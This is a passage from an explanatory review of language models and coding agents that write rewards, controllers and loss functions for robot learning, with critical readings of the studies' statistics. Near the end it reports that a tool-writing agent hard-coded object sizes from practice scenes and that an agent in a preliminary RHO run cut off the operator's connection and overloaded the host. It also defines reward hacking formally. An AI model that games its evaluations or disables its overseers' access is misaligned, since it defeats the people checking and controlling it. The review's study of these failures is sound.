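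The results are much better with one recording from the real robot and a narrower goal. In PyRUA-DataFarm, which Li and colleagues also describe, a coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from a single calibration episode and writes a controller that performs it. A video model makes the simulated episodes look like real footage, and a policy learns by imitating them. On five two-handed tasks with real robots, policies trained on 100 such episodes succeeded in 93 of 100 trials, compared with 84 for policies trained on the same number of episodes steered by people. With an unfamiliar tablecloth and coloured light, they succeeded in 87, compared with 46. This is good evidence that a simulator rebuilt from real data can produce useful training material. But the policies learned from demonstrations rather than a generated reward, and the realistic video may explain much of the gain under new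 lighting.

### When the writer and the simulator share an error

A more accurate simulator should lead to better rewards, because $F$ then comes closer to measuring performance on the robot and the language model receives a more accurate record. The language model also has its own knowledge, so it and the simulator can correct each other's errors. If GPT-4 rewards the wrong direction of movement, training in the simulator usually reveals the mistake. If the simulator's floor is too soft, GPT-4 may know enough about real floors to reward gentle landings anyway. But an error that GPT-4 and the simulator share won't show up in any of the loop's measurements.

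Here is how this works out for the running robot, when $F$ measures only speed:

| Simulated floor | Landing penalty | What happens in the search |
|---|---|---|
| Too soft | Included | The penalty stays at zero and costs no speed |
| Too soft | Left out | Nothing suggests a problem |
| Correct | Included | The robot learns to land more softly, probably at some cost in speed |
| Correct | Left out | The robot lands hard, and $F$ doesn't count it |

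The second row shows the shared error. The policy gets a good score and the record contains no warning, but the real robot's legs take 678 N at every hard landing.

The other rows show that a better simulator doesn't always give a better reward. On the soft floor, the penalty doesn't slow the robot down, so a search that ranks by speed doesn't favor rewards without it. Once the floor is correct, the penalty does slow the robot down, and the search will tend to drop it. Correcting the physics improves the reward only if $F$ also accounts for hard landings, for example by ending an episode when the force exceeds what the legs can bear.

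In DrEureka's yoga ball task, people supplied the missing knowledge by describing the real ball's bounce in the prompt. This works only for errors someone already knows about.

A reward and a simulator are more likely to share errors when the same language model writes both. Suppose a model overlooks hard landings in 20% of the rewards it writes, and 10% of separately built simulators have a badly wrong floor. If the two errors are independent, they coincide in 2% of cases. If the model also writes the simulator and always repeats its oversight there, they coincide in 20%. Li and colleagues warn that a model that writes both a task and its success check can likewise misread the instruction in both. It is unknown how often this happens, and Li and colleagues found no study of how many programs accepted by a complete automated loop later fail an independent check.

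Some systems separate the roles to reduce the risk. In PyRUA-DataFarm, one agent writes the success check and can't change it after another agent starts work on the controller. An independent reviewer then examines each episode. Gym-Anything for Robotics, a system in which coding agents build whole simulations, adds an agent that tries to break each simulation with legal robot actions. It found real defects in about three quarters of the 25 simulations. But if all the agents run on the same language model, they may still miss the same errors. A force reading from the real robot would reveal the soft floor no matter which model wrote the simulator.

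## Coding agents that run the training themselves

In Eureka, GPT-4 only writes reward functions, and a fixed script runs the rest of the loop. A coding agent is a language model connected to software that lets it read and edit files, run commands and see the output, so it can do the script's work too. It can check the logs during a training run, stop the run, look for a fault anywhere in the project and decide what to try next.

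Eureka searches for the best reward function $R$ and keeps everything else fixed. An agent that can edit the whole project also searches over the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ and the simulated world $M$:

$$\max_{R,\ \mathcal{A},\ M} F(\mathcal{A}_M(R))$$

The agent can change the learning algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ by adjusting hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) or switching to a different training method. It can also change the simulated environment $M$, including the terrain, the curriculum and the positions from which episodes start. It can therefore fix faults that no reward function could. But researchers usually measure the fitness score $F$ in $M$ as well, so the agent can raise its score by making the environment easier, without changing the code for $F$.

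### Seventy training runs for a four-legged robot

In *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research*, Khandelwal and Gupta (2026) had Claude train a simulated robot with 12 joints to follow speed commands over rough ground. Claude worked in OpenCode, a coding environment, and made more than 70 training runs in 14 rounds on a workstation with four graphics cards.

A person gave Claude short instructions, such as to tune two learning methods or consult published training code, and Claude chose the details. It edited reward weights and terrain, changed the number of simulated robots, fixed start-up errors, launched runs and killed those that hung. The study did not compare Claude with a human researcher or a fixed script, so it can't show whether Claude did better than either would have.

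Runs that froze were the main obstacle at first. Eureka's script could only have dropped a candidate whose run froze, but Claude looked for the cause. It tried other curriculum settings, larger memory buffers and fewer robots, which only delayed the freeze. In round six it compared terrains and found that runs on ground with boxes and stair shapes kept freezing, while runs on a mixture of bumps and slopes finished. The boxes and stairs, which Khandelwal and Gupta treat as the practical root cause, were probably only part of it, because many later runs on the smoother ground froze too. Round 11 was the first in which every run finished.

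Claude didn't invent the reward terms that helped. It copied four from openly available code for training four-legged robots: a reward for moving diagonal pairs of legs together, a penalty on uneven time in the air, a term for left-right symmetry, and one for foot contact when the robot has no command to move. It then tuned the weights, mostly one at a time:

| Round | Main change | Total reward | Velocity error |
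|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | Moderate penalties, stronger gait and tracking rewards | 116.3 | 0.29 |
| 9 | Tracking weights raised to 7 and 3.5 | 168.4 | 0.27 |
| 11 | Gait weight halved, stronger height and posture penalties | 153.0 | 0.266 |
| 12 | Stronger penalty on uneven time in the air | 153.4 | 0.263 |
| 13 | Tracking weights raised to 8 and 4 | 174.1 | 0.282 |

The last run has the highest reward, but its velocity error is worse than in the two runs before it. Its tracking weights are a seventh higher than in round 12, so the tracking rewards would have grown by 14% even if the robot had moved exactly as before. The total reward grew by 13%. Khandelwal and Gupta report a 16-fold rise in reward between the first round and round eight, which exaggerates the progress for the same reason, as their own warning about comparing totals implies. The best velocity error fell by about 31%, from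 0.38 in round three to 0.263 in round 12.

The velocity errors aren't fully comparable either, because Claude removed the boxes and stairs between measurements. It had a good reason, but the new ground was probably easier, and the final error wasn't measured on stairs.

Khandelwal and Gupta conclude that Claude had searched the space of settings thoroughly, but the values it tried for five settings allow 1,008 combinations, and the settings interact. In round seven, policies trained with weights of 10 on the height and posture penalties and a contact penalty of 0.1 fell in every episode. The best configuration also uses weights of 10 on the height and posture penalties, but with a much weaker contact penalty and stronger tracking rewards. Tuning one weight at a time can easily miss such combinations.

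### ENPIRE: closing the loop on real robots

*ENPIRE* (Xiao, Xie and colleagues, 2026) returns results from real robots to coding agents, which DrEureka did not do with GPT-4. It uses eight robot stations, each with two arms, cameras, a graphics card and its own agent. The tasks are pushing a T-shaped block onto a target (Push-T), putting pins into 4 mm holes, seating a graphics card in a motherboard, and cutting a zip tie.

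A simulator can restart an episode instantly and look up whether the robot succeeded. On a real table, something has to put the objects back and judge the result. In ENPIRE's first stage, the agent writes programs for both jobs, and people assess them:

- **Reset.** The program finds the objects with the cameras, picks them up and returns them to a starting position. For tasks that need precision, it starts the next attempt just before the difficult part, for example with the pin already held over the hole.
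- **Verification.** A person records a few minutes of successes and failures, and the agent writes a function that tells them apart. For fastening a zip tie, the function checks in two camera views that the strap passes through the head, in under 150 milliseconds. For the pins, it combines the camera image with the depth of insertion and the measured force.

Xiao and colleagues then freeze these programs, so in the second stage the agent can call them but can't change them. The agent edits the training code to raise the success rate. This reverses Eureka's arrangement, because the reward is a fixed 1 or 0 from the verifier and the agent changes how the robot learns. The agent can use reinforcement learning, imitation of recorded demonstrations, hand-written control code or a mixture.

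On the pin task, the agents' most effective change was an extra term in reinforcement learning that keeps the policy close to the demonstrated actions. It raised the success rate by 10.8 percentage points. A correction to the low-level controller added 1.3 points, and a new batch size added 0.9. The agents shared their code through Git, so each could copy what had worked at another station.

Xiao and colleagues report success rates of 99% on Push-T, the pins and the zip tie, though not with every agent. The three agents they tested (Codex with GPT-5.5, Claude Code with Opus 4.7 and Kimi Code with K2.6) all solved Push-T in simulation with hand-written control code, but two failed on the real robot, where friction and contact vary from trial to trial.

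Using more robots saved time but was much less efficient. Going from one station to eight cut the time for Push-T from about five hours to two, and for the pins from more than an hour and a half to about 40 minutes. Push-T therefore took about 16 robot-hours with eight robots, compared with five with one. The agents also used disproportionately more tokens, and each robot spent more time idle while its agent read the other agents' work.

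ENPIRE's title calls the process "policy self-improvement", but it is the agent that improves the policy. *Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) points out that learning to grasp more reliably does not enable a policy to edit a training script. The agents' notes did help with a later task, though. Agents given a written summary of the pin experiments in their prompt reached a high success rate at seating the graphics card.

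### What ENPIRE counts as success

An episode counts as a success if the robot completes the task within a limit of eight retries. Xiao and colleagues chose this measure because a useful robot has to recover from its mistakes. It is much easier to satisfy than success at the first try. If eight attempts were independent and each succeeded 44% of the time, the robot would complete the task in

$$1 - 0.56^8 \approx 0.99$$

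of the episodes. The real attempts aren't independent, since the policy can react to what went wrong, so this calculation doesn't give ENPIRE's actual success rate per attempt.

Retries also give the verifier more chances to pass a failed attempt by mistake. If it wrongly passes 2% of failed attempts, a robot that never succeeds would still score about 15% when allowed eight attempts. The agent uses the verifier's output both to train and to report progress, so neither its training results nor its reported progress would reveal the error. Checking two camera views reduces this risk, and a person could estimate the remaining error by watching a sample of the final episodes.

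The agents' goal was 100% success over 50 consecutive episodes. A policy with a true success rate of 95% would pass this test about 8% of the time. An agent that keeps testing gets many chances to pass by luck, so testing on 50 new episodes after the agent has stopped would give stronger evidence.

### Rewriting the controller instead of training one

An agent can also drop reinforcement learning and write the control program itself. In *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026), a simulated robot arm runs one episode under a Python controller. Claude Code then reads the controller, a log and selected camera images, works out what went wrong, and rewrites the controller for the next episode. The method trains no network and needs no reward function.

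Lifting a cube took three calls to the model. In the first episode, the arm never got past the approach because the vision code misjudged the depth by 2.5 cm. In the second, the gripper pushed down on the cube while closing. The third version fixed both problems and then succeeded in four further trials with random starting positions. Placing a can in a bin took two calls, and the resulting controller succeeded in all 20 further trials. The can result is much stronger evidence of reliability, since a controller that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of passing four trials in a row.

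Stacking one cube on another took 20 versions. Claude first adjusted the movements, without any success. The fault was a wrong sign in the conversion from image to position, which caused errors of 5 to 8 cm. Correcting the vision code raised the success rate to 70%, and further changes raised it to 91%. In the remaining failures, the fingers knocked the lower cube. Claude correctly identified this problem but didn't find a way to avoid it. OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.3 solved none of the three tasks within the same number of iterations, so the method depends heavily on the agent.

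*HexaShell* (Gao, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) keeps the language model involved during the episode. The model writes a few lines of Python, reads the result and the new images, then writes the next few lines. Fourteen general tools move the arms, find objects and measure their positions, so the model never has to estimate a distance by eye. On RoboDojo, a benchmark of 42 simulated tabletop tasks, GPT-6 Astra succeeded 69.9% of the time with these tools and no task-specific advice. The RoboDojo team's own agent reached 22.5% with the same model, though on different test layouts.

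Adding about a page of advice for most tasks raised the success rate to 85.0%. Another agent drafted the advice from records of earlier attempts, and a person reviewed it. For plugging in a charger, the advice includes keeping the hand level and releasing the plug only once it is fully seated. With this advice, the robot succeeded in 28 of 30 episodes instead of nine.

HexaShell also completed 76 of 90 episodes on real two-armed robots. Successes per task ranged from five out of ten for taking a papaya off a plate to ten out of ten for covering coloured blocks with cups in order. GPT-6 Astra judged these episodes because the real robots had no automatic checker.

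### When each approach is cheaper or stronger

The main difference in cost is what it takes to test one idea:

| System | What the model writes | What one test needs | Is the model needed afterwards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward function | A training run in simulation | No |
| ENPIRE | Training or control code | Trials on a real robot, often after training | Usually not |
| Act-Observe-Rewrite | Complete controller | One episode | No |
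| HexaShell | A few commands at a time | One episode | Yes, throughout every episode |

Li and colleagues say that testing a control program takes one episode, which lasts seconds to minutes. By contrast, a full run of Eurekaverse, in which a language model writes training terrains, takes 24 hours on eight graphics cards and costs about $15 in model fees.

Writing the controller works well when the robot mainly lacks information, such as where an object is or which step comes first. A person can also read and edit the code. HexaShell needs no training for a new task, but its model calls cost money in every episode. If a robot will repeat one movement thousands of times, a trained policy or a finished controller may be cheaper.

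Training works better when success depends on fast reactions that are hard to write down. HexaShell's simulations pause while the model thinks, which a running robot can't do. A humanoid's controller may have to send commands 50 times a second, and writing it by hand requires knowing how to keep the robot balanced. HexaShell's most common failure was an object slipping from the fingers, and advice in words could not fix the grasping code underlying its tools. ENPIRE's results on Push-T also support this, since hand-written control often failed when friction varied.

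Kumar likewise expects reinforcement learning to reach higher peak performance where large-scale training helps, and his method to adapt to a new task faster and more cheaply. The argument is sound, but he didn't run Eureka on his three tasks, so the saving and the loss in performance are both unmeasured.

### How well current agents do robot engineering

*RLE-Bench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 combinations of model and coding software on 51 simulated robot engineering tasks. (This Ma and Gao are not the researchers behind Eureka and HexaShell.) The tasks cover direct control, training policies, perception and mechanical design, which are weighted equally in the overall index.

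The task closest to reward design is training a humanoid to copy 20-second recordings of a person dancing, fighting, running, sprinting, or falling and getting up. The agent gets a working PPO program and four hours with one graphics card, and it can change the training environment freely. The benchmark then tests the policy in a different version of the simulator with altered physics, delays and pushes. Copying the motion earns up to 70 points and staying upright up to 30, with deductions for jerky movement and falls. In the other policy task, the agent designs and trains a network that controls robot arms from camera images and instructions.

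| Model | Overall index | Humanoid motion | Arm control | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 73.4 | 78.9 | 63.9 | $39.00 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 64.0 | 77.6 | 65.4 | $22.81 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.4 | 76.8 | 63.0 | $27.01 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 48.7 | 64.0 | 52.2 | $17.17 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 38.9 | 68.0 | 53.5 | $0.40 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 16.3 | 13.2 | 28.8 | $2.35 |

The three best models score almost the same at training policies, although their overall scores differ by up to 20 points. GPT-6 Astra's lead comes mostly from direct control and perception, which depend on interpreting images. DeepSeek's model scored far lower overall but got 68 on humanoid motion, and its average cost over all tasks was about 1% of Astra's. Someone who only wants policies trained may not need the most capable model. But each score comes from one selected run, so differences of a few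 points mean little.

In the arm control tasks, agents could request test scores while they worked, and this usually helped. In 29 of 36 sessions, the agent's final version scored higher than the first one it tested. Where the final test resembled these practice tests, the two scores agreed to within 5 points. But in two of the four arm control tasks, the final test added disturbances that the agents had not seen, and scores were 19 and 41 points lower than in practice. Some agents trained against disturbances they invented, but none closed the gap.

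Agents failed in a similar way on the mechanical design tasks. They had to design a wheeled base that could carry any of three robot arms. The instructions listed every property that would be scored, including stability, but did not include the tests. Most of the 11 designs passed the structural checks, but all of them scored zero for stability under load with the worst of the three arms.

### Agents and the code that judges them

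None of these studies reports an agent that altered its own evaluation code to get a better score, but in most of them the agent had little opportunity to do so. ENPIRE freezes the verifier before policy training begins. While the agent is writing the zip-tie verifier, it can study the mistakes on a labelled test set, but it can't train on that set or change how the accuracy is calculated. RLE-Bench runs its final tests in a separate environment with hidden starting conditions, and HexaShell's sandbox blocks access to the simulator, the task code and the network. The lack of reported tampering is therefore good evidence for these precautions, but only weakly indicates what agents would do without them.

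An agent can also exploit a test without editing it. Before HexaShell, Gao and colleagues built a version in which one agent attempted RoboDojo tasks and another wrote or repaired tools after each failure. After 769 rounds, the second agent had written about 78,000 lines of code. An audit found that the tools for seven tasks contained object sizes copied from the practice scenes, although the robot was supposed to measure them itself. When Gao and colleagues froze the tools and reran them on the 420 practice episodes, only 36% succeeded. On 420 public episodes, the tools succeeded 157 times, compared with 284 for HexaShell's general tools and 351 for those tools with the written advice. The two systems differ in other ways, so it is unclear how much of the gap the copied sizes explain.

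Control over resets can change a score just as much. Suppose a policy succeeds from 95% of easy starting positions and 40% of hard ones. It scores 67.5% if half the starts are hard, but 95% if the reset program always puts the object in an easy position. On Li and colleagues' benchmark, Embodied First Exam, GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 28% of tasks using only the robot's sensors and 53% when it could also return to saved states without limit. In 66% of those successes, the episode began from a saved state, so the agent could retry a hard stage without repeating the earlier ones. Such resets are useful for finding faults, but a real robot can't return to a saved state.

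Giving agents broad access creates risks beyond their effect on the score. ENPIRE's agents run commands without asking permission and have unrestricted internet access, though each works in a sandbox limited to one project. In a preliminary run of another robot system, RHO, an agent cut off the operator's remote connection and overloaded the host computer with endlessly multiplying processes. A system like ENPIRE needs both a software sandbox to help protect the computer and limits on the robot's force and range of movement to help protect people nearby.

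In the study of the four-legged robot, Claude could edit both the terrain and the reward, and some of the evidence came from training logs instead of standardised test episodes. Forbidding terrain changes would have blocked Claude's most useful repair. A separate set of test episodes that included stairs, run on a simulator that could handle them, would have kept the measure of success fixed while letting Claude change the training terrain freely.

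## Language models that write loss functions

In the study of the four-legged robot, Claude could change the learning algorithm as well as the reward. Other researchers use a language model to search over learning algorithms alone, often varying only the loss function. The loop works like Eureka's, except that the language model writes a loss function instead of a reward function.

### Rewards and losses

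A reward function scores what happened. For the gripper on a rail, it might be minus the distance $d$ to the target:

$$r(s) = -d(s)$$

This formula contains the state $s$ but not the policy's parameters $\theta$, the numbers inside its network. A loss function takes the parameters and some data as inputs, and training changes the parameters in whatever direction lowers the loss. A simple loss for reinforcement learning is

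$$L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} A_i \log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$ is the probability the policy gives action $a_i$ in state $s_i$. As in PPO, the advantage $A_i$ measures how much better than usual the action turned out. Lowering $L$ makes better actions more likely.

The reward affects PPO's loss only through the advantages, so when GPT-4 rewrites a reward in Eureka, the advantages change but the loss formula stays the same. A search over losses changes the formula itself. A new reward can change which policy is best, while a new loss usually changes how quickly and reliably training finds a good one. The distinction is less clear when a model learns from fixed data without a separate reward, as in the best-known search over losses.

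### Turning preferences into a loss

Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024), in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*, searched for loss functions that train a language model on people's preferences. Each training example has a prompt $x$, a preferred reply $y_w$ and a rejected reply $y_l$. The older approach first trains a reward model on such pairs, then uses reinforcement learning to raise the score it gives the language model's replies, with a penalty, weighted by $\beta$, for drifting from the starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

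*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO, that replaces both steps with a single loss. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) gives the derivation. For any reward $r$, the best policy under the penalty is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives $r = \beta \log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The last term is the same for both replies to a prompt, so it cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other. What remains is $\beta\rho$, with

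$$\rho = \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

The number $\rho$ measures how far training has shifted the model towards the preferred reply. At $\rho = 0$ nothing has changed, and at $\rho = 4$ the odds of the preferred reply over the rejected one have grown about 55-fold. The Bradley–Terry model turns the difference in reward into a probability, and the negative logarithm of that probability is the DPO loss:

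$$\ell_{\text{DPO}} = \log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\right)$$

Other functions of $\beta\rho$ can take its place. People had already tried several, including a squared error and a hinge, which is zero once $\beta\rho$ reaches 1.

### How GPT-4 searched for a better loss

The search by Lu and colleagues ran as follows:

1. Give GPT-4 four known losses with their scores, and ask for a new one in Python, with its reasoning.
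2. Run quick tests on the code. If it fails, return the error message and ask again.
3. Fine-tune a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with the new loss, always with $\beta = 0.05$.
4. Have GPT-4 grade the model's answers to the 80 questions of MT-Bench, a conversation benchmark, on a scale up to 10.
5. Add the average grade to the prompt and ask for the next loss.

GPT-4 tried about 100 losses. It received only the final grade for each, with nothing like Eureka's record of the training run.

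GPT-4 sometimes misread even the scores. Its first proposal in the published log, which added a margin of 0.1 to the DPO loss, scored 7.71. GPT-4 then wrote that this loss had beaten the hinge and squared losses, although those had scored higher, at 7.88 and 7.84.

The same proposal gives an estimate of the noise in the scores. The margin changes $\beta\rho$ by only $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so the updates differ from DPO's by at most about 0.5%. Yet its score was 0.18 below DPO's 7.89. Most of that drop probably comes from chance in the training, the sampled answers or the grading. The best loss in the search scored 7.98, only 0.09 above DPO.

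GPT-4 named that best loss "Dynamic Blended Adaptive Quantile Loss", but the code calculates an adaptive quantile and never uses it. As in Eureka, GPT-4's label does not reliably describe what the code does.

### The DiscoPOP loss

Lu and colleagues chose a different loss as their main result because it did well on further tests and had an unusual shape. They named it DiscoPOP, for Discovered Preference Optimization. With $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$ and $\tau = 0.05$, it is

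$$\ell_{\text{DiscoPOP}} = \left(1 - \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\right)\log\left(1 + e^{-\beta\rho}\right) + \sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)\,e^{-\beta\rho}$$

The first part is the DPO loss and the second is an exponential loss. The weight $\sigma(\beta\rho/\tau)$ shifts from the first to the second as $\rho$ grows. At $\beta = 0.05$ the two losses have these values:

| $\rho$ | DPO | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|
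| −20 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| −2.37 | 0.75 | 0.79 |
| 0 | 0.69 | 0.85 |
| 1.44 | 0.66 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.31 | 0.37 |

DPO's loss always falls as the model moves towards the preferred reply, but DiscoPOP's rises as $\rho$ goes from −2.37 to 1.44. Every pair starts at $\rho = 0$, within that range, so the first updates push the model towards the rejected replies. A person would probably have taken this for a bug and discarded the loss.

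Lu and colleagues suggest that the hump may help by adding randomness or by catching pairs with unreliable labels. After training on movie reviews, 1.35% of the pairs lay within the hump, and the two replies in those pairs were much closer in quality than in the others. That fits the idea about unreliable labels, but pairs without a clear winner would tend to stay near $\rho = 0$ under DPO too, so the result isn't strong evidence that the hump is useful.

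### Results on other tests

When a search tries 100 losses on a noisy benchmark, some will score high by luck, so tests outside MT-Bench matter more. AlpacaEval 2.0 uses a GPT-4 model to compare answers to single questions. The summarisation test compares the trained model's summaries with ones that people had preferred.

| Test | DPO | Published DPO model | DiscoPOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval, wins against GPT-4 | 11.2% | 12.0% | 13.2% |
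| The same, adjusted for length | 12.8% | 14.7% | 14.8% |
| Summaries, wins against preferred ones | 88.3% | – | 87.6% |
| The same, adjusted for length | 82.8% | – | 81.9% |

The second column shows the model that Hugging Face released, which was trained with the ordinary DPO loss. DiscoPOP leads it by 0.05 percentage points after adjustment for length. The unadjusted AlpacaEval figures have standard errors of about 1 point, which don't include the variation from training the model again. DiscoPOP was slightly behind on summaries. In a third test, where a small model had to write positive movie reviews, DiscoPOP earned somewhat more reward than DPO at low values of $\beta$ while staying closer to the starting model.

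In 2024 Lu and colleagues called DiscoPOP state of the art. Their figures better support the more modest but still notable claim that GPT-4 could write losses about as good as those of human experts. The loss that scored highest overall on MT-Bench, however, did worse than DPO on AlpacaEval, with a win rate of 10.7%.

Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP failed to train properly when $\beta$ was 0.01 or less, or 2.5 or more, probably because the search had only used 0.05. At 0.01 the model got stuck writing mostly negative reviews, and at the high values training collapsed. GPT-4's original code also applied $\beta$ inconsistently in five of the seven losses they list, so they corrected the formulas by hand before varying $\beta$. They also note that the search relied on a closed model and that they had barely explored how best to prompt it.

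### Revising GRPO

Later searches gave the language model more information and let it change more of the algorithm. In *From AI Assistant to AI Scientist*, Xia, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had Gemini 3 Pro revise GRPO, here applied to groups of replies to the same prompt. Their system, POISE, stores each algorithm's code, training curves and scores with a written diagnosis of what worked. They used every candidate to train a maths model with 1.5 billion parameters on the same 5,000 problems.

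The best weighted score on six maths benchmarks rose from 47.8 to 52.5 over 64 algorithms, including GRPO. More than 70% of the gain comes from one competition, AIME 2025, where the number of problems solved in at least one of 32 attempts rose from eight of 30 (26.7%) to 13 (43.3%). Xia and colleagues call the benchmarks held-out, and the model didn't train on them, but the search used the weighted score on these benchmarks to choose which algorithms to develop. The 52.5 is therefore the best of 64 results on the score used for selection.

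One of the two headline discoveries is also less new than its name suggests. "Analytic-variance scaling" divides each advantage by

$$\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{G}\textstyle\sum_i r_i^2 - \mu^2}$$

where $\mu$ is the mean reward in a group of $G$ replies. This is just the standard deviation of the group, which GRPO already uses. With one correct reply in eight and rewards of 1 and 0, both formulas give 0.33. The variant does differ in how it treats very small deviations, and it came with a stricter format penalty and a lower bonus for randomness. Those changes, or luck, must explain its gain of 3.1 points over GRPO.

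The other discovery, validity masking, addresses a fault in GRPO, which can reinforce wrong answers when other replies in the group are badly formatted. Suppose a group has four badly formatted replies that earn −1 and four well-formatted wrong answers that earn 0. The mean is −0.5, so GRPO gives the wrong answers an advantage of +1 and makes them more likely. Validity masking calculates the mean and spread from the well-formatted replies only. With light smoothing, the wrong answers then get an advantage of about −0.45. Xia and colleagues introduced validity masking together with other changes, and they treat their explanations of the gains as hypotheses.

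POISE kept three parent algorithms in each round, whereas Eureka keeps one program. The highest-scoring parent led to the strongest descendant in 10 of 21 rounds, compared with about seven expected by chance. A candidate's current score is therefore only a rough guide to how well its revisions can perform.

### Rewriting algorithms for control tasks

*RLDISCOVER* (Li, Ge and colleagues, 2026) applied the idea to the simulated control tasks also used in reward design. A language model rewrote up to five components of a learning algorithm, including its losses, its exploration bonus and how it estimates future rewards. The starting algorithms were PPO, DQN and SAC (a standard method for continuous control).

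RLDiscover tests candidates in stages to save computing time. Each gets a short training run of 50,000 steps, the promising ones get two runs of 200,000 steps, and five finalists get three runs of a million steps. For 230 candidates, this took about 87 GPU-hours, compared with an estimated 1,330 for testing all of them in full.

The evolved program beat its starting program on all 26 combinations of task and algorithm, with a median gain of 39.8% for SAC. But when the search started from good open-source versions of SAC, the median gain on nine tasks was 2.6%. On four of those nine, the program evolved from the weaker starting program did worse than the unmodified open-source version. Much of the 39.8% gain therefore came from fixing a weak starting program.

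The comparison is also biased towards the evolved programs, because Li and colleagues chose the best of five finalists using the same three runs whose results they report. If all five were only as good as the baseline, the best of them would still beat it by chance on a given task five times out of six, and on all nine tasks 19% of the time. The gains of 20% or more on three tasks are therefore stronger evidence than the wins on all nine.

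The largest ratios need the same caution. On a task where an arm picks up and places an object, the average return rose 141-fold, from 6.8 to 964.7, but the new algorithm learned the task in only one of its three runs. Those runs returned 2.9, 2,887.3 and 3.9.

Sygkounas, Loutfi and Persson (2026), in *Evolutionary Discovery of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms via Large Language Models*, adapted REvolve to evolve complete update rules instead of reward functions. They prohibited standard building blocks, such as a network that predicts future reward, to force the language model away from algorithms it knew. They tested each candidate rule in 25 training runs, with five random seeds on each of five tasks. The best rules written by GPT-5.2 reached a fitness of 0.65 to 0.69 on a scale where 1 is the upper reference score, while those by Claude 4.5 Opus reached 0.37 to 0.47. After further tuning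 of their constants, the discovered algorithms were competitive with PPO and SAC on several benchmarks.

### How this differs from reward design

All these searches have a fitness function $F$, but it measures different things:

| System | What the language model writes | $F$ | One full test of a candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eureka | Reward function | Task score in the simulator | Under 2.5 GPU-hours |
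| DiscoPOP search | Preference loss | GPT-4's grades on MT-Bench | 4 GPU-hours, plus grading |
| POISE | Variant of GRPO | Weighted score on six maths benchmarks | One training run on eight A100s |
| RLDiscover | Parts of SAC, PPO or DQN | Return on one task | 4 to 10 GPU-hours |
| Sygkounas and colleagues | Complete update rule | Average return on five tasks | At most 5 GPU-hours |

In the last two rows, $F$ is the return under the environment's own reward, which Eureka replaces. A flaw in that reward would therefore affect both training and the choice of algorithm.

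The trials take roughly as much compute as in reward design, so these searches can't test many candidates. *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?* (2025) notes that searches with language models usually test tens of algorithms, while older symbolic searches test thousands.

Searching for a loss may be more worthwhile than searching for a reward, because a successful loss is less tied to one task. A reward for turning a cube refers to fingertips and cube orientations, so it won't run in an environment without them. DiscoPOP needs only four log-probabilities per pair and runs on any set of preferences, though this doesn't guarantee a better result, and it showed no gain over DPO in the summarisation test. Li and colleagues report that selected RLDiscover programs also worked on tasks that weren't used in the search that produced them. *Meta-Learning Objectives for Preference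 Optimization* (2024) tuned a family of losses on simulated robot tasks, without using a language model, and then transferred the result to language models.

A narrow $F$ can mislead more when the result is meant for wider use. A user may need a reward that works in only one environment, but a loss that suits only 80 MT-Bench questions has failed as a general method. *EvoRank* (2026), a study of search-ranking programs, recommends measuring the noise in the evaluation before starting the loop, then checking with one hand-built candidate that effects larger than the noise are possible, and basing the final decision on a separate audit. For DiscoPOP, measuring the noise would have meant training with the plain DPO loss several times, at 30 minutes a run.

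In DiscoPOP and POISE, language models write code for training other language models. Sakana AI, where some of the DiscoPOP researchers worked, called the idea "LLM-squared". GPT-4 and Gemini write the code, which is used to train a much smaller model, so the models that write the code do not improve themselves. To make the models self-improving, Lu and colleagues propose having the trained models write the next losses. In *EvoMU* (2026), an open model with only 4 billion parameters wrote losses for making language models forget chosen data, and these matched or beat strong human designs.

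GPT-4 wrote the DiscoPOP losses and graded the models trained with them during the search, and GPT-4 models also judged AlpacaEval and the summaries. If GPT-4 favours a certain style of answer, a loss that encourages that style would do well in all three tests. Only the movie-review test used a different judge, a small classifier that measures how positive a text is.

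## High scores with the wrong behaviour, and how to detect them

Like the searches for loss functions, every reward search optimises a score that stands in for what people want, and a policy can raise that score without doing what they want. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) gave the first formal definition of this failure.

### The formal definition

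Let $J_1(\pi)$ be the expected return of a policy $\pi$ under the written reward, and $J_2(\pi)$ its expected return under a reward that captures the true goal. The two rewards are hackable, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains two policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ with

$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad \text{and} \quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi')$$

Switching from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ then looks like progress but makes the result worse.

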